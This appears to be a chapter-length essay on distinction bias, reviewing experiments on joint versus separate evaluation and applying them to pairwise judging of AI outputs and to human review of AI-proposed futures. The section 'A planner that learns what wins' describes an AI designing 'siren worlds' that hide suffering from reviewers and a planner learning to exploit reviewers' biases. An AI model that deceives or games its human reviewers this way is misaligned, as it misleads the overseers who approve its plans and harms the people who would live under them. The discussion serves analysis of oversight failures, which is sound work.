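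Hsee and Zhang cite an observation by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler about judgments of fairness. Consumers rarely compare an event with others when they judge whether it is fair, but theorists of fairness compare scenarios, and so give too much weight to factors that hardly affect consumers' judgments. A reviewer who wants to predict whether tenants will feel cheated by a rent increase should therefore imagine learning about that increase alone. The reviewer still has to compare rents to answer a different question, which is whether the plan charges similar tenants similar rents.

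### Felt and unfelt differences

For any difference between two plans, such as a rent increase, a reviewer needs to ask whether it matters only because people feel it. If so, the reviewer needs to know how large it will seem to people who live under just one plan, and comparing the plans side by side is likely to exaggerate it. If the difference matters even when nobody feels it, residents' failure to notice it is no reason to discount it, and a reviewer who judges each plan alone may miss it.

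Deaths averted are the clearest example of an unfelt difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city of a million people would have 40 road deaths a year under one plan and 60 under another. Over 30 years, 600 more people would die under the second plan. If each death lowered the happiness of ten relatives and friends by 2 points on a ten-point scale for a year, the 20 extra deaths each year would reduce the city's average happiness by 0.0004 points, too little for a survey to detect. Most residents would not know that their streets were more dangerous than they could have been. A reviewer who asked only how life would feel under each plan would treat the plans as equal.

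A utilitarian might object that these deaths matter precisely because of experience, since the victims lose years of life they would have enjoyed. The reviewer would then have a different reason for counting the deaths but would still have to count them, because none of the surviving residents feels that loss and it wouldn't appear in their ratings.

A reviewer can ignore extra living space if residents would feel no better with 70 square metres than with 60 and the space has no other benefit. Other benefits need checking because a difference that nobody notices may still have important consequences. People can't smell a small increase in fine dust, but it may damage their hearts. Ten extra square metres that don't affect a couple's mood might later let them take in an elderly parent. A reviewer should ask what each difference leads to before deciding that it doesn't matter.

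Many features of a plan have both kinds of value. Patients feel a shorter wait at a hospital, but not a slightly better chance of surviving an operation. People disagree about which kind of value some other features have. Some would say that a right to vote or the survival of a rare species has value even if no resident would ever miss it, while others would say that it matters only through its effects on someone's life. Psychological experiments can't settle that disagreement, because they can show that residents wouldn't notice the loss but not whether the loss matters.

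A reviewer can misjudge the size of a difference even when that difference matters regardless of how anyone feels about it. An extreme third plan, with 1,000 road deaths a year, could make the gap between 40 and 60 deaths look trivial. Giving people a reference figure instead of a second option can cause a different error. In another of Caviola and colleagues' experiments, 143 people saw a charity that saved two lives for $1,000. Those who read only that it saved two lives would have given an average of $287, while those who read that it saved two out of every ten people at risk would have given $224. The second group found the figure easier to judge but would have given less for the same number of lives. A reviewer can avoid both errors by counting the lives at stake.

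## How people and models judge AI outputs in pairs

AI developers also choose between joint and separate evaluation when they collect judgments of what their systems write. In a pairwise comparison, a judge sees two outputs and picks the better one. In a pointwise rating, a judge scores one output at a time, often from 1 to 7. These methods match Hsee and Zhang's two modes only roughly, because a judge who scores a hundred answers in a row will remember some earlier ones. The judge may be a person or another language model, which is faster and cheaper than a person.

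Pairwise comparisons strongly influence how language models behave. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will pick. They then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. Developers also use comparisons to rank models, for example on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. More recently, researchers have tested whether models can compare AI-written research proposals, the use closest to a review of proposed futures.

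Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually gets one answer. Developers who train models on comparisons are therefore using joint evaluation to choose answers for people who will mostly be in separate evaluation. If distinction bias extends to written answers, a model trained this way would learn to improve qualities that stand out when two answers are compared but that a user who sees only one would hardly notice.

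### One score for each answer

Developers usually turn pairwise choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, whose assumptions Xing (2026) examines in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*. The formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)),

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The model assumes that an answer has the same score whatever it is paired with. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, A must therefore beat C 88% of the time.

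Human judgments don't always behave as if each option had a single score. In Hsee and Zhang's poem experiment, 80 buyers seemed like a success when considered alone but a disappointment beside 240. Xing found that votes on Chatbot Arena don't fit single scores exactly either. If they did, the leads around a loop of models, from A to B to C and back to A, would add up to zero, but the totals differed from zero by more than chance would explain.

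Xing proposes uneven attention as the explanation. Judges can see at a glance that an answer is long, fluent or confident, but may need a lot of time to find a subtle error. When they split evenly between two answers, the answers may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way that few judges notice. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in quality.

Uneven attention can put the wrong answer first even when the majority is right about every pair. In an invented example, A is the best of three answers, C is the worst, and each pair gets 100 votes. A beats both B and C by 52 to 48 because its advantages are hard to see. B beats C by 62 to 38 because C's faults are obvious beside B. When every pair gets the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry ranking follows the total number of votes won, so B comes first with 110, ahead of A with 104 and C with 86.

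If judges magnified every difference by the same factor, the scores would spread out but their order would stay the same. A good fit doesn't show that the scores are right, because if judges always gave the same bonus to a confident tone, their votes would fit the model perfectly and the bonus would become part of the scores. Distinction bias could therefore affect a set of comparisons without making them inconsistent.

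### How often the format changes the verdict

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) checked whether the answer that scored higher on its own also won a direct comparison. Human annotators and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored single answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model, on a scale of 1 to 7. They also compared the same answers in pairs, with ties allowed. People judged 500 of the pairs checked, and GPT-3.5 judged 42,000.

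| Ratings and comparisons gave | Human annotators | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Scoring the answers and comparing them in pairs gave different results in almost 60% of cases, mostly because only one of the two methods produced a tie. People gave equal scores to 41% of the pairs and called 31% equal when they compared them. Equal scores are likely on a seven-point scale, especially since about 80% of the answers scored above 4.

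Ordinary disagreement between people could account for most of this. When Bansal and colleagues checked one annotator's comparisons against the majority verdict of three others, the two matched 62.7% of the time, counting a tie called by only one side as half a match. Scored the same way, the table's human figures show ratings and comparisons matching about 63% of the time. By that measure, changing the format altered verdicts about as often as changing the annotator did, so the 60% figure alone is weak evidence that the format matters.

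A further experiment provides somewhat better evidence. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. Human judges then compared the chosen answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Randomly picked answers won 33.9% of the time, answers picked by the ratings-trained model won 39.2%, and answers picked by the comparison-trained model won 45.1%. This six-point lead for the comparison-trained model disappeared when the judges scored answers singly instead. The two reward models then improved the win rate by about the same amount, 5.0 points for ratings and 4.3 for comparisons.

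With 553 test questions, a six-point lead is only about as large as its margin of error, though the pattern was similar when GPT-3.5 was the judge. If the effect is real, training on comparisons produces answers that look better mainly in comparisons, and the win rate may overstate the benefit to a user who reads only one answer.

### Differences that should not count

Comparison may also make judges respond to differences that have nothing to do with quality. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with four open language models as judges. They recorded which answer each judge preferred in pairs from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended test conversations. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and the judge decided again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when judges compared the two answers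 directly, and in 9% when they scored each answer separately. The rates were almost the same for all three kinds of rewriting.

A rewrite may also improve an answer, and open-ended questions have no objective measure of quality. Tripathi and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test, in which each prompt contained three formatting rules that a program could check, such as the number of paragraphs. They told the judges to consider only these rules. Both answers in a pair followed all three, so the right verdict was a tie. When judges scored the answers separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the model. In pairwise comparisons, the same judges called a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the instructions allowed ties.

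This resembles the gap between joint and separate ratings in the poem experiment. But equal scores were correct in the formatting test only because the answers were equally good. A judge that gave nearly every answer a 6 would also have done well on that test, but would have missed real differences in quality between other answers.

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested judges on pairs of answers with a real difference in quality. They used 1,131 human verdicts on ordinary answers from MT-Bench and 319 pairs from LLMBar, where one answer follows the instruction and the other looks polished but does not. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human verdict.

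| Judge | Ordinary answers, rated singly | Ordinary answers, compared | Misleading answers, rated singly | Misleading answers, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Comparing answers side by side helped every judge when the answers were ordinary but hurt when they were misleading. Some of the benefit may come from the scoring scale, because a judge that gives two answers the same whole number can't express a slight preference. The harm was much smaller for the strongest judge, GPT-4o (2 points), than for GPT-3.5 Turbo (16 points). All of these models are now old, so the effects may differ in size for current judges.

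Jeong and colleagues also asked judges to explain their verdicts, and read 100 explanations that led to a wrong choice. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the worse answer's weaknesses and preferred it anyway. The judges often gave those weaknesses too little weight against the same answer's more obvious attractions. The researchers therefore had judges assess each answer alone before comparing the two.

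Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, keep the comparison but train the judge to list the differences between two answers and label each as material or immaterial. Mistakes in facts or reasoning are material, while length and decorative formatting are immaterial unless the user asked for them. The judge turns the material differences into criteria, applies these to both answers and picks a winner. During training, it earns a reward only if its choice matches the human label, and the reward is larger if its reasons match a reference list of material differences.

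Their larger judge, with 8 billion parameters, scored 73.1% on the chat part of RM-Bench, a test that penalises judges for being swayed by style, compared with 67.2% for GPT-4o. But on ordinary chat comparisons in another test, RewardBench, it scored 89.4%, below GPT-4o's 96.1%. Attention to subtle differences may have made it somewhat less accurate on easy comparisons. Since GPT-4o dates from 2024, these results are weak evidence of how the method would compare with the best general models of late 2026.

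The method also can't correct an exaggeration that people share. Chen and colleagues discard training examples in which the verdict disagrees with the human preference, so if people overvalue a difference when they see two options together, the judge will learn to do the same. A judge could also reasonably call ten extra square metres of living space material, but that label doesn't measure how much happier the space would make anyone.

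### Similar answers and popular answers

When two outputs are nearly identical, people's preferences between the models that wrote them become unstable. Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Compare without Despair*, had two models summarise 100 news articles several times each. Raters saw five pairs of summaries for each article, with one summary from each model in every pair. They picked the same model consistently only 46% of the time.

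Ghosh and colleagues propose a measure called separability to predict when this will happen. They calculate how similar each model's outputs are to one another, take the higher of the two figures, and subtract the average similarity between one model's outputs and the other's. Separability is low when the two models write much the same thing, or when both vary so much that neither has a recognisable style. Raters were more consistent on articles with high separability.

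Inconsistent choices may still be correct, because each pair contained new summaries and a model may write a better one on its second attempt. Distinction bias would produce consistent choices, because someone who exaggerates a small difference of degree should prefer the slightly better option every time. Ghosh and colleagues show a different risk, that the result of a single comparison between two similar sources may depend on which examples the judge happened to see.

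An output that wins a comparison may also do worse outside it. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. They divided the answers to each question into four levels by votes, then had four language models try to rank answers from the different levels. The models picked the most popular answer 8% to 16% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Claude's rankings had a weak positive correlation with the votes (0.18), while the other three models' rankings had almost no correlation or a slightly negative one.

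When Zhang and colleagues asked models to write answers that would get more votes, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. On the real sites, popular answers stood out more for emotional appeal and memorable wording, and explicit reasoning was weakly associated with fewer votes. Yet when people compared AI answers with real ones from the same sites, they said they would rather endorse the AI answer in 60% of 134 pairs, though they thought the real answer sounded more human in 93%.

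These results show that a model's version of a popular answer can be far from what voters reward, but they don't show that the preferred answers were less useful. Votes depend on how good an answer is, how many people see it, and when they see it, and a funny answer may get more votes than a correct one. Voters can also see several answers on the same page, so their votes don't cleanly measure how people judge each answer on its own. Nobody posted the AI answers, so it is unknown whether they would have received fewer votes than the real ones.

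### Choosing between research proposals

Research proposals are more like plans for the future than chatbot answers, because they describe work not yet done. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test had missed. Ten AI safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, viewing three at a time. Four researchers scored each set of three, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

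Before the discussions, the preferences implied by one researcher's scores agreed with those of others only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement was 68% for judgments that researchers made after discussion and with strong confidence. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. More often, the two disagreed about how well a technique would work or how much weight to give qualities such as importance and novelty.

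For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time. For this estimate, they randomly drew each proposal's score from one of two researchers who had not discussed it with the first, much as if a different person had rated each proposal. On the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The 77% figure may be lower partly because people use a five-point scale differently.

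The best model in the August 2026 test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and most of the others did no better than chance. With so few pairs, each result has a margin of error of about ten points. Fable 5 did about as well when it scored proposals one at a time, matching 58% of the labels. Other details of the presentation mattered more than this change in format. Reversing the order of a pair changed models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its original question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

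TASTE measures agreement with experts, not distinction bias. A model could match all 92 labels and still exaggerate the differences between proposals, if the researchers exaggerated them too. The researchers scored three proposals side by side, so any distinction bias they had would be in the labels. Nobody carried out the projects, so we don't know how much better the preferred ones would have turned out. Requiring a two-point gap also removed the close pairs, where exaggerating one advantage is most likely to change the choice.

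### Verdicts without experience

Researchers could run a test like Hsee and Zhang's on AI outputs by giving one group of home cooks a recipe from a chatbot, giving a second group another recipe, and asking each cook how much they enjoyed the meal. A third group would compare the two recipes and predict the difference in enjoyment. People in a fourth group would each see only one recipe and predict how enjoyable the meal would be.

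None of these studies of AI outputs measured what it was like to use the answers. Some could show that a pairwise verdict was wrong by an outside standard, such as whether an answer followed a formatting rule, but that doesn't measure how an answer feels to use. A pointwise rating doesn't measure this either, because the judge has only read the answer and has not relied on it.

Most of the clearest results also come from model judges, which may respond to irrelevant features for different reasons than people do. A model may prefer longer answers because its training rewarded length, even if it has nothing like a reference point or a forecast of someone's happiness. Its errors can look like distinction bias but have a different cause, so a change that corrects them may not work on people.

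## Whether reviewers of AI-proposed futures would make the same error

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people who compare AI-proposed futures exaggerate the differences between them. Such an experiment would be hard to complete, because nobody can report how it feels to live in a future that has only been proposed. For now, we can only infer an answer from experiments with poems, chocolates and charities. The answer depends on whether a review would meet the conditions under which Hsee and Zhang expect the bias.

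### Conditions that favour the bias

The most basic condition for the error is that reviewers compare futures while residents don't. Reviewers almost certainly would, because they would evaluate multiple plans jointly, and even a single plan invites comparison with the present, which Hsee and Zhang also count as joint evaluation. Residents born after the choice would know our present only from history, so a difference that strikes the reviewer might mean little to them.

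Residents would make comparisons too, but mostly with each other. Hsee and Zhang think this is why richer people are somewhat happier than poorer people in the same society. The owner of an old Dodge may envy a neighbour's new Jaguar. Even comparisons with their parents wouldn't make later generations happier than earlier ones, because each generation would gain the same happiness from being richer than the one before. A reviewer's table might compare average income across plans, a difference residents would never see, and leave out the gap between rich and poor within each plan that they would see every day.

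Reviewers would also be choosing for others, which makes the error harder to correct. The buyer in Hsee and Zhang's loudspeaker story grew so annoyed with the ugly pair that he moved it to the basement, and he may choose differently next time, but someone who picks a plan for the 2060s may never learn how it turned out. The bias doesn't require choosing for others, since students in the chocolate experiment chose the same way for themselves as for others.

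Some reviewers would belong to groups the plans affect, and comparing plans might correct a different error in their judgment. *If you rise, I fall* cites earlier work on policies that benefit one group more than another. People who considered a single policy tended to focus on which group received more, while people who compared policies paid more attention to whether each would leave their own group better or worse off. Some behavioural scientists therefore recommend choosing public policies by comparing them.

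It is less certain that strong plans would differ mostly in degree. Screening makes this more likely, because if a planning system discards every plan that involves hunger or forced labour, the remaining plans are all on the good side of those reference points and may differ mainly in how much space, income or leisure they offer. But a system asked for variety could propose one future without paid work and another that keeps it, and most people would feel that as a difference in kind.

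The closest evidence comes from research plans. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four human reviewers gave AI-written and expert-written plans similar average scores of about 3.5 out of 5, though they often disagreed with one another. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compares 36 proposals that people developed with AI and 34 that people developed together, which human judges gave average overall scores of 3.45 and 3.41. These similar averages suggest that reviewers may often face plans with no obvious winner, where slightly exaggerating a difference can decide the choice. However, they don't show that the individual plans were alike or that they differed only in degree.

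If plans differed only in degree, reviewers might make many wrong predictions but few harmful choices. Residents who would hardly notice the differences lose little whichever plan is chosen. A wrong choice harms them much more when the rejected plan had an advantage in kind.

Proposed futures would also have attributes unfamiliar to reviewers, such as how many hours a week a child spends with an AI tutor. Residents will know what is normal in their world, but a reviewer may not know this reference point, and so can't tell a difference of degree from a difference of kind.

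However, an unfamiliar number does not always dominate a comparison. When Wong and Feldman repeated the study of two programmers, people who saw both candidates offered the two almost the same salary, even though one had far more experience in the unfamiliar computer language.

### Conditions that would weaken it

Expertise protects reviewers from this error less reliably than it seems to. *Evaluating Transformative Decisions* (Chituc, Paul and Crockett, 2021) contrasts a gem trader, who can judge a diamond's cut, colour and clarity, with a naive shopper, who judges mainly by size. The trader will buy the better investment, but when choosing a ring for someone else, may give too much weight to a flaw the wearer would never notice. Expert reviewers might likewise exaggerate differences that mean little to residents, even when they look at one plan at a time. Knowledge of residents' lives would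 probably help them more than knowledge of the attribute being judged.

Experts also disagree about how much each criterion should count. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) examines reviews for ICLR, a machine-learning conference whose reviewers score papers on several criteria and give an overall rating. It estimates how the reviewing community as a whole turns criterion scores into ratings, then measures how far each review departs from that pattern. The median departure was about 0.8 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and 1% of reviews were more than 3 points off. In a simplified process that accepts the 29% of papers with the highest average ratings, using the community's weights would change 16% of the decisions. Those weights aren't necessarily right, and differences in weighting are a separate problem from distinction bias. But they mean two experts could agree on every feature of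 two futures and still rank them differently.

Experts may also judge better when they compare options. *Evaluating multiple candidates simultaneously reduces racial disparities in promotion and tenure* applies the reasoning behind Bohnet and colleagues' hiring experiment to academic promotions.

The bias should be weaker for attributes that people feel directly, such as pain. Hsee and Zhang cite the economist Richard Easterlin's observation that health and widowhood affect happiness more than income or home size does. He attributes this to people adapting less easily to poor health or widowhood, and Hsee and Zhang add that these are differences of kind. A reviewer is therefore unlikely to overestimate how much chronic illness matters, but might still exaggerate the importance of a small difference in average fitness.

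Exaggeration is also harmless when one plan is at least as good as another in every respect. But a sensible planning system would discard the inferior plan before review. Each remaining plan would then have some advantage over every other, unless two were equally good in every respect. Reviewers would therefore be left with trade-offs, where exaggeration can change the choice.

Reviewers would therefore probably overestimate some differences, especially in figures whose meaning residents have to learn. How often this would make them choose the wrong plan is much less certain, because that depends on what they would give up in exchange.

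### Futures that nobody has experienced

The students who predicted how they would feel about chocolate had eaten it before. In the 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people facing some major decisions have no such experience to draw on. An experience is epistemically transformative if people can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes what they care about. Becoming a parent may be both.

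In *Transformative Experience*, an overview of the debate, Villiger (2024) explains why this is a problem for rational choice. On the usual account, a person estimates how good each possible outcome would be, multiplies that by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. Part of an outcome's goodness is what Paul calls its subjective value, which depends on what the outcome is like to live through. Someone who can't imagine an outcome doesn't know its subjective value and so can't calculate the total.

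Several philosophers reply that people can ask those who have had the experience, or roughly imagine it by combining more familiar ones. Villiger also cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no less accurately than their feelings about familiar ones. But people often mispredict their feelings about familiar outcomes too.

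Paul is concerned with people making authentic choices about their own lives. A reviewer choosing for a million residents, by contrast, could use any accurate estimate of how those residents would feel, including an average. But nobody has lived in the proposed future, so nobody can supply the data.

Villiger (2026) argues in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* that AI can't supply the estimate either, even if it draws correct conclusions from all the available data. Suppose a model uses a woman's messages, photographs and viewing habits to predict how much she would value being a parent. It still has to generalise from other people, or from her attitudes to other things. She could chat with a simulation of herself as a parent, but the simulation wouldn't have experienced parenthood. Even a perfect forecast would leave open whether to judge the outcome by her present values or by those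 she would have afterwards.

This argument is less damaging for reviewers, who don't need to know a particular person's values. A model might use evidence from people who already live with some part of the plan, such as a four-day working week. This is harder when the parts of a future are familiar but their combination is new.

Other researchers have questioned how much subjective value matters to people's decisions. In a 2018 study that Chituc and colleagues later repeated, Reuter and Messerli asked people how they would decide whether to have a child, become a vampire or live on an Earth ruled by aliens. Participants rated the importance of six criteria from 0 to 10. The table gives the average ratings for the decision to have a child.

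| Criterion | Reuter and Messerli | Chituc and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing it with one's partner | 8.66 | 9.27 |
| Financial costs | 8.26 | 8.95 |
| Fit with one's goals in life | 7.85 | 8.70 |
| What being a parent would feel like | 7.68 | 8.01 |
| Openness to becoming a different person | 6.43 | 7.51 |
| Reading about the pros and cons | 5.45 | 6.96 |

Reuter and Messerli's model gives each criterion a weight, and the weights add up to 1. One criterion is subjective value, or what the experience would feel like. If scores on each criterion run from 0 to 1, an unknown subjective value can reverse the choice only when its weight is larger than one option's combined lead on the other criteria. Reuter and Messerli call subjective value central only if its weight is at least one half. In their results the weight was about 17%, so they concluded that people can often make such decisions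 rationally without knowing what the experience would feel like.

That threshold is very hard to meet with six criteria. If a participant gave subjective value the maximum rating of 10, its weight would reach one half only if the other five ratings averaged 2 or less. Equal ratings for all six would give each a weight of about 17%. The result therefore shows that people consider many things, but not that they care little about what parenthood feels like.

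Chituc and colleagues suspected evaluability bias, in which people give subjective value less weight because they can't assess it. They recruited 100 adults aged 18 to 40 who had no children, repeated the ratings, and described an imaginary machine that would let participants spend 24 hours in a possible future as a parent, then return with vivid memories and no time lost. Seventy-six percent said they would use it, and 91% of those would pay. The median offer was $150, but a few very large offers, including one of $10 million, raised the mean to $137,450.

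People who were uncertain about having children were the most interested. Of those who leaned towards having children but weren't sure, 96% would use the machine, compared with 47% of those who were certain they didn't want any. Many participants said the visit would help them decide. Chituc and colleagues admit that novelty may have attracted some people, but argue that it doesn't explain why uncertainty made such a difference.

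The answers are good evidence that people want to know what parenthood is like, but weaker evidence that they gave this less weight because it is hard to assess, since nobody rated the criteria again after learning more. Chituc and colleagues suggest two better tests. One would check whether the weights change after a preview, and the other would ask parents about having a second child, since they already know much of what it is like. *How the evaluability bias shapes transformative decisions* (2024) develops the same explanation and reports new results that support it.

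Chituc and colleagues did not vary whether people considered options together or one at a time, so their experiment can't show how comparison affects subjective value. But it suggests a risk for reviewers. Seeing a figure of 70 square metres helps a reviewer interpret a figure of 60, but reading about one unfamiliar way of life may not help anyone imagine another.

Comparing futures side by side could therefore make the printed figures easier to judge without making it any clearer what living in each future would be like. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* cites evidence that people who compare options rely more on quantities and less on feelings. If reviewers did the same, they would give the figures more weight even if they didn't exaggerate how happy extra space makes people. This would be evaluability bias, which could lead to the same wrong choice as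 distinction bias.

### Ranking futures on the few measures they share

Psychologists call a difference alignable if it lies on a dimension that both options have, such as the average income under two plans. A feature that only one plan offers, such as living for centuries or merging memories, is not an alignable difference. People find alignable differences easier to compare, so reviewers of two very different futures may rely on the few measures the futures share, such as income and life expectancy, even if these have little to do with what makes either future attractive.

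Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, offer a more radical explanation of why such choices are difficult. They argue that people have no universal scale of value and can compare options only in terms of a particular "covering value". In their example, a university chooses between two candidates for a post. One has an h-index, a measure of research citations, of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. Walasek and Brown deny that a 22-point lead in h-index can outweigh, or fail to outweigh, a 3-point lead in teaching.

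On their account, people who face several covering values can base their choice on just one or count how many each option wins. Counting ignores the size of each lead, so a plan with one extra square metre per home gains as much credit for space as a plan with fifty. A trivial difference could therefore decide the choice even if the reviewer knew that nobody would feel it.

Counting can also produce a circle. Suppose that three plans rank as follows.

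| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | A | B | C |
| Income | B | C | A |
| Freedom | C | A | B |

Plan A beats plan B on health and freedom, B beats plan C on health and income, and C beats A on income and freedom. A reviewer who compared two plans and then compared the winner with the third could choose any of the three, depending on which two came first.

Walasek and Brown's view is controversial because most economic and psychological models assume a common scale, and some brain research seems to support one. They restrict their argument to everyday choices, such as apartments and jobs, and leave aside goods such as human dignity and freedom, so applying it to whole futures is an extrapolation. They also point out that a preference reversal may mean only that a different value has become relevant, in which case it needn't be an error.

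Shared measures can also mislead people in another way. Hsee and Zhang describe an experiment in which people chose between a short task worth 60 points and a long one worth 100. The points could only be exchanged for ice cream, with 60 points getting vanilla and 100 getting the same amount of pistachio. Most people chose the long task, although most preferred vanilla. Hsee and colleagues call this medium maximization, which means pursuing the immediate payoff instead of what it is for. A reviewer could similarly choose the plan with the higher national income while believing people would be happier under the other.

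### A planner that learns what wins

The plans discussed so far were fixed, but a planning system may adapt to its reviewers. In a familiar AI safety argument, a malicious AI is allowed only to propose futures for human approval. It could design a "siren world", which looks irresistible but hides terrible suffering in details that reviewers never examine, because they can inspect only a small part of a whole world.

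The argument also applies without a malicious AI. If siren worlds are possible, a search through every possible future for the reviewers' favorite might find one by accident. More often, it would find "marketing worlds", which contain no deliberate trap but seem better than they are. The search picks the future with the highest score, and a future that devotes all its resources to impressing reviewers will probably outscore one that devotes some of them to its residents. This would hold even if genuinely good futures outnumbered siren worlds, as they should if making people happy is easier than faking their happiness.

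One proposed remedy is to search less hard, for example by accepting any future that meets a reasonable standard. Another is to consider only the futures that 25 yes-or-no decisions could produce, which number about 33 million. That is probably too few to include a marketing world by chance, provided that none of the decisions puts a system in charge that is itself trying to impress reviewers. A less intense search reduces the pressure to exploit reviewers' mistakes, but it doesn't make the futures good.

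This argument doesn't depend on distinction bias, because it would also apply to reviewers who read one plan at a time, as long as their approval differed from a future's real value in some way that a search could exploit. Removing the bias wouldn't reveal hidden suffering. But the bias adds a predictable mistake that the planner could learn to exploit without hiding anything.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner can spend ten units of resources on larger homes or more pleasant streets. Reviewers who compare plans expect each unit to add 0.2 points of happiness if spent on homes and 0.1 on streets. They are right about the streets, but residents would gain only 0.02 points per unit from larger homes. A planner rewarded for winning comparisons spends everything on homes, which gives residents 0.2 points instead of the 1 point they would have gained from streets. This loss is serious,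 but much smaller than the disaster of a siren world.

If AI judges choose the shortlist, the planner may learn their preferences too. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Claude Opus 4.8 gave AI-written plans an average of 4.47 and human-written ones 3.59, while ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave 4.41 and 3.47. The human reviewers found no such gap, and they gave the AI-written plans their lowest marks for feasibility, timeline and risk awareness. A small advantage promised in an AI-written plan may therefore be unrealistic, even if no one exaggerates its effect on happiness.

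AI judges can also have specific preferences. In *Beyond Better Ideas*, GPT-4.1 rated proposals that people developed with AI 0.35 points higher for broad applicability than proposals they developed with other people, whereas human judges rated them 0.16 points lower. A planner trained on such a judge's ratings might learn to promise wide benefits that people wouldn't find convincing. Neither study shows that side-by-side comparison caused these differences.

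### When an unacceptable future looks only slightly worse

The poem ratings suggest that comparison can also make a difference of kind look smaller when the options include more extreme ones. For example, a reviewer who also sees two futures of great abundance might think a future in which many people go hungry is only a little worse than one in which everyone has just enough.

This matters most when an ambitious plan might fail. The ratings from the poem experiment give a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Suppose 0 buyers represents an unacceptable future, 80 a tolerable one and 240 an excellent one. A reviewer must choose between a plan that certainly leads to the tolerable future and a plan that leads to the unacceptable one with probability *q* and otherwise to the excellent one.

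If the reviewer maximises average happiness and uses the joint ratings of 1.66, 3.34 and 8.54, the risky plan looks better as long as

*q* < (8.54 − 3.34) / (8.54 − 1.66) ≈ 0.76.

With the separate ratings of 2.18, 7.14 and 7.86, it is better only if

*q* < (7.86 − 7.14) / (7.86 − 2.18) ≈ 0.13.

The reviewer would accept up to a 76% chance of disaster, when the residents' own ratings would justify at most 13%. This is because comparison causes two errors that add together. It makes the excellent future look much better than the tolerable one, and the tolerable one look hardly better than the unacceptable one.

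These percentages can't be applied to real plans because they come from students imagining book sales and are calculated as if each point on the rating scale were an equal amount of happiness. Real reviewers might also refuse a high risk of disaster on principle, whatever the average. A future that violates people's rights may be unacceptable even if its residents feel content, and happiness ratings wouldn't show that.

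The evidence for this opposite error is also mixed. In the word-list experiment, people who compared four tasks predicted the gap between negative and positive words almost exactly. In the chocolate experiment, people underestimated the difference between recalling a failure and recalling a success, but they saw only those two tasks, so more extreme options can't have been the cause. When Anvari and colleagues repeated the poem experiment, they confirmed that comparison doesn't exaggerate the gap between no buyers and 80, but this doesn't show that comparison shrinks it.

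## Ways of arranging the review

Reviewers will usually know that several plans exist, but whoever organises the review can decide what each of them sees and in what order.

### Three ways to audition loudspeakers

Hsee and Zhang return to the loudspeaker shop to explain how people might choose better. A salesperson could let a customer try two pairs of speakers in any of these ways:

1. Both pairs stand side by side. The customer switches between them with a remote control and says which he enjoys more.
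2. Both pairs stand side by side, but the customer concentrates on one, writes down his overall impression, and then does the same with the other.
3. The pairs are in different rooms. The customer listens to one, writes down his impression, goes away for a cup of tea and then listens to the other.

Hsee and Zhang suspect that the customer is most likely to choose well with separate rooms and least likely with the remote control, but they did not test the three methods against each other. They add that friends, professionals and even decision-making experts usually encourage direct comparison.

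Their experiments with word lists and chocolates give the conjecture some support, because people who predicted their feelings about a single option were fairly accurate. But those people did not know about the other options, whereas a customer who comes back from his cup of tea still remembers the first pair. Figures are probably easier to remember than sounds. A reviewer who read "70 square metres" before the break will read "60 square metres" afterwards as ten fewer.

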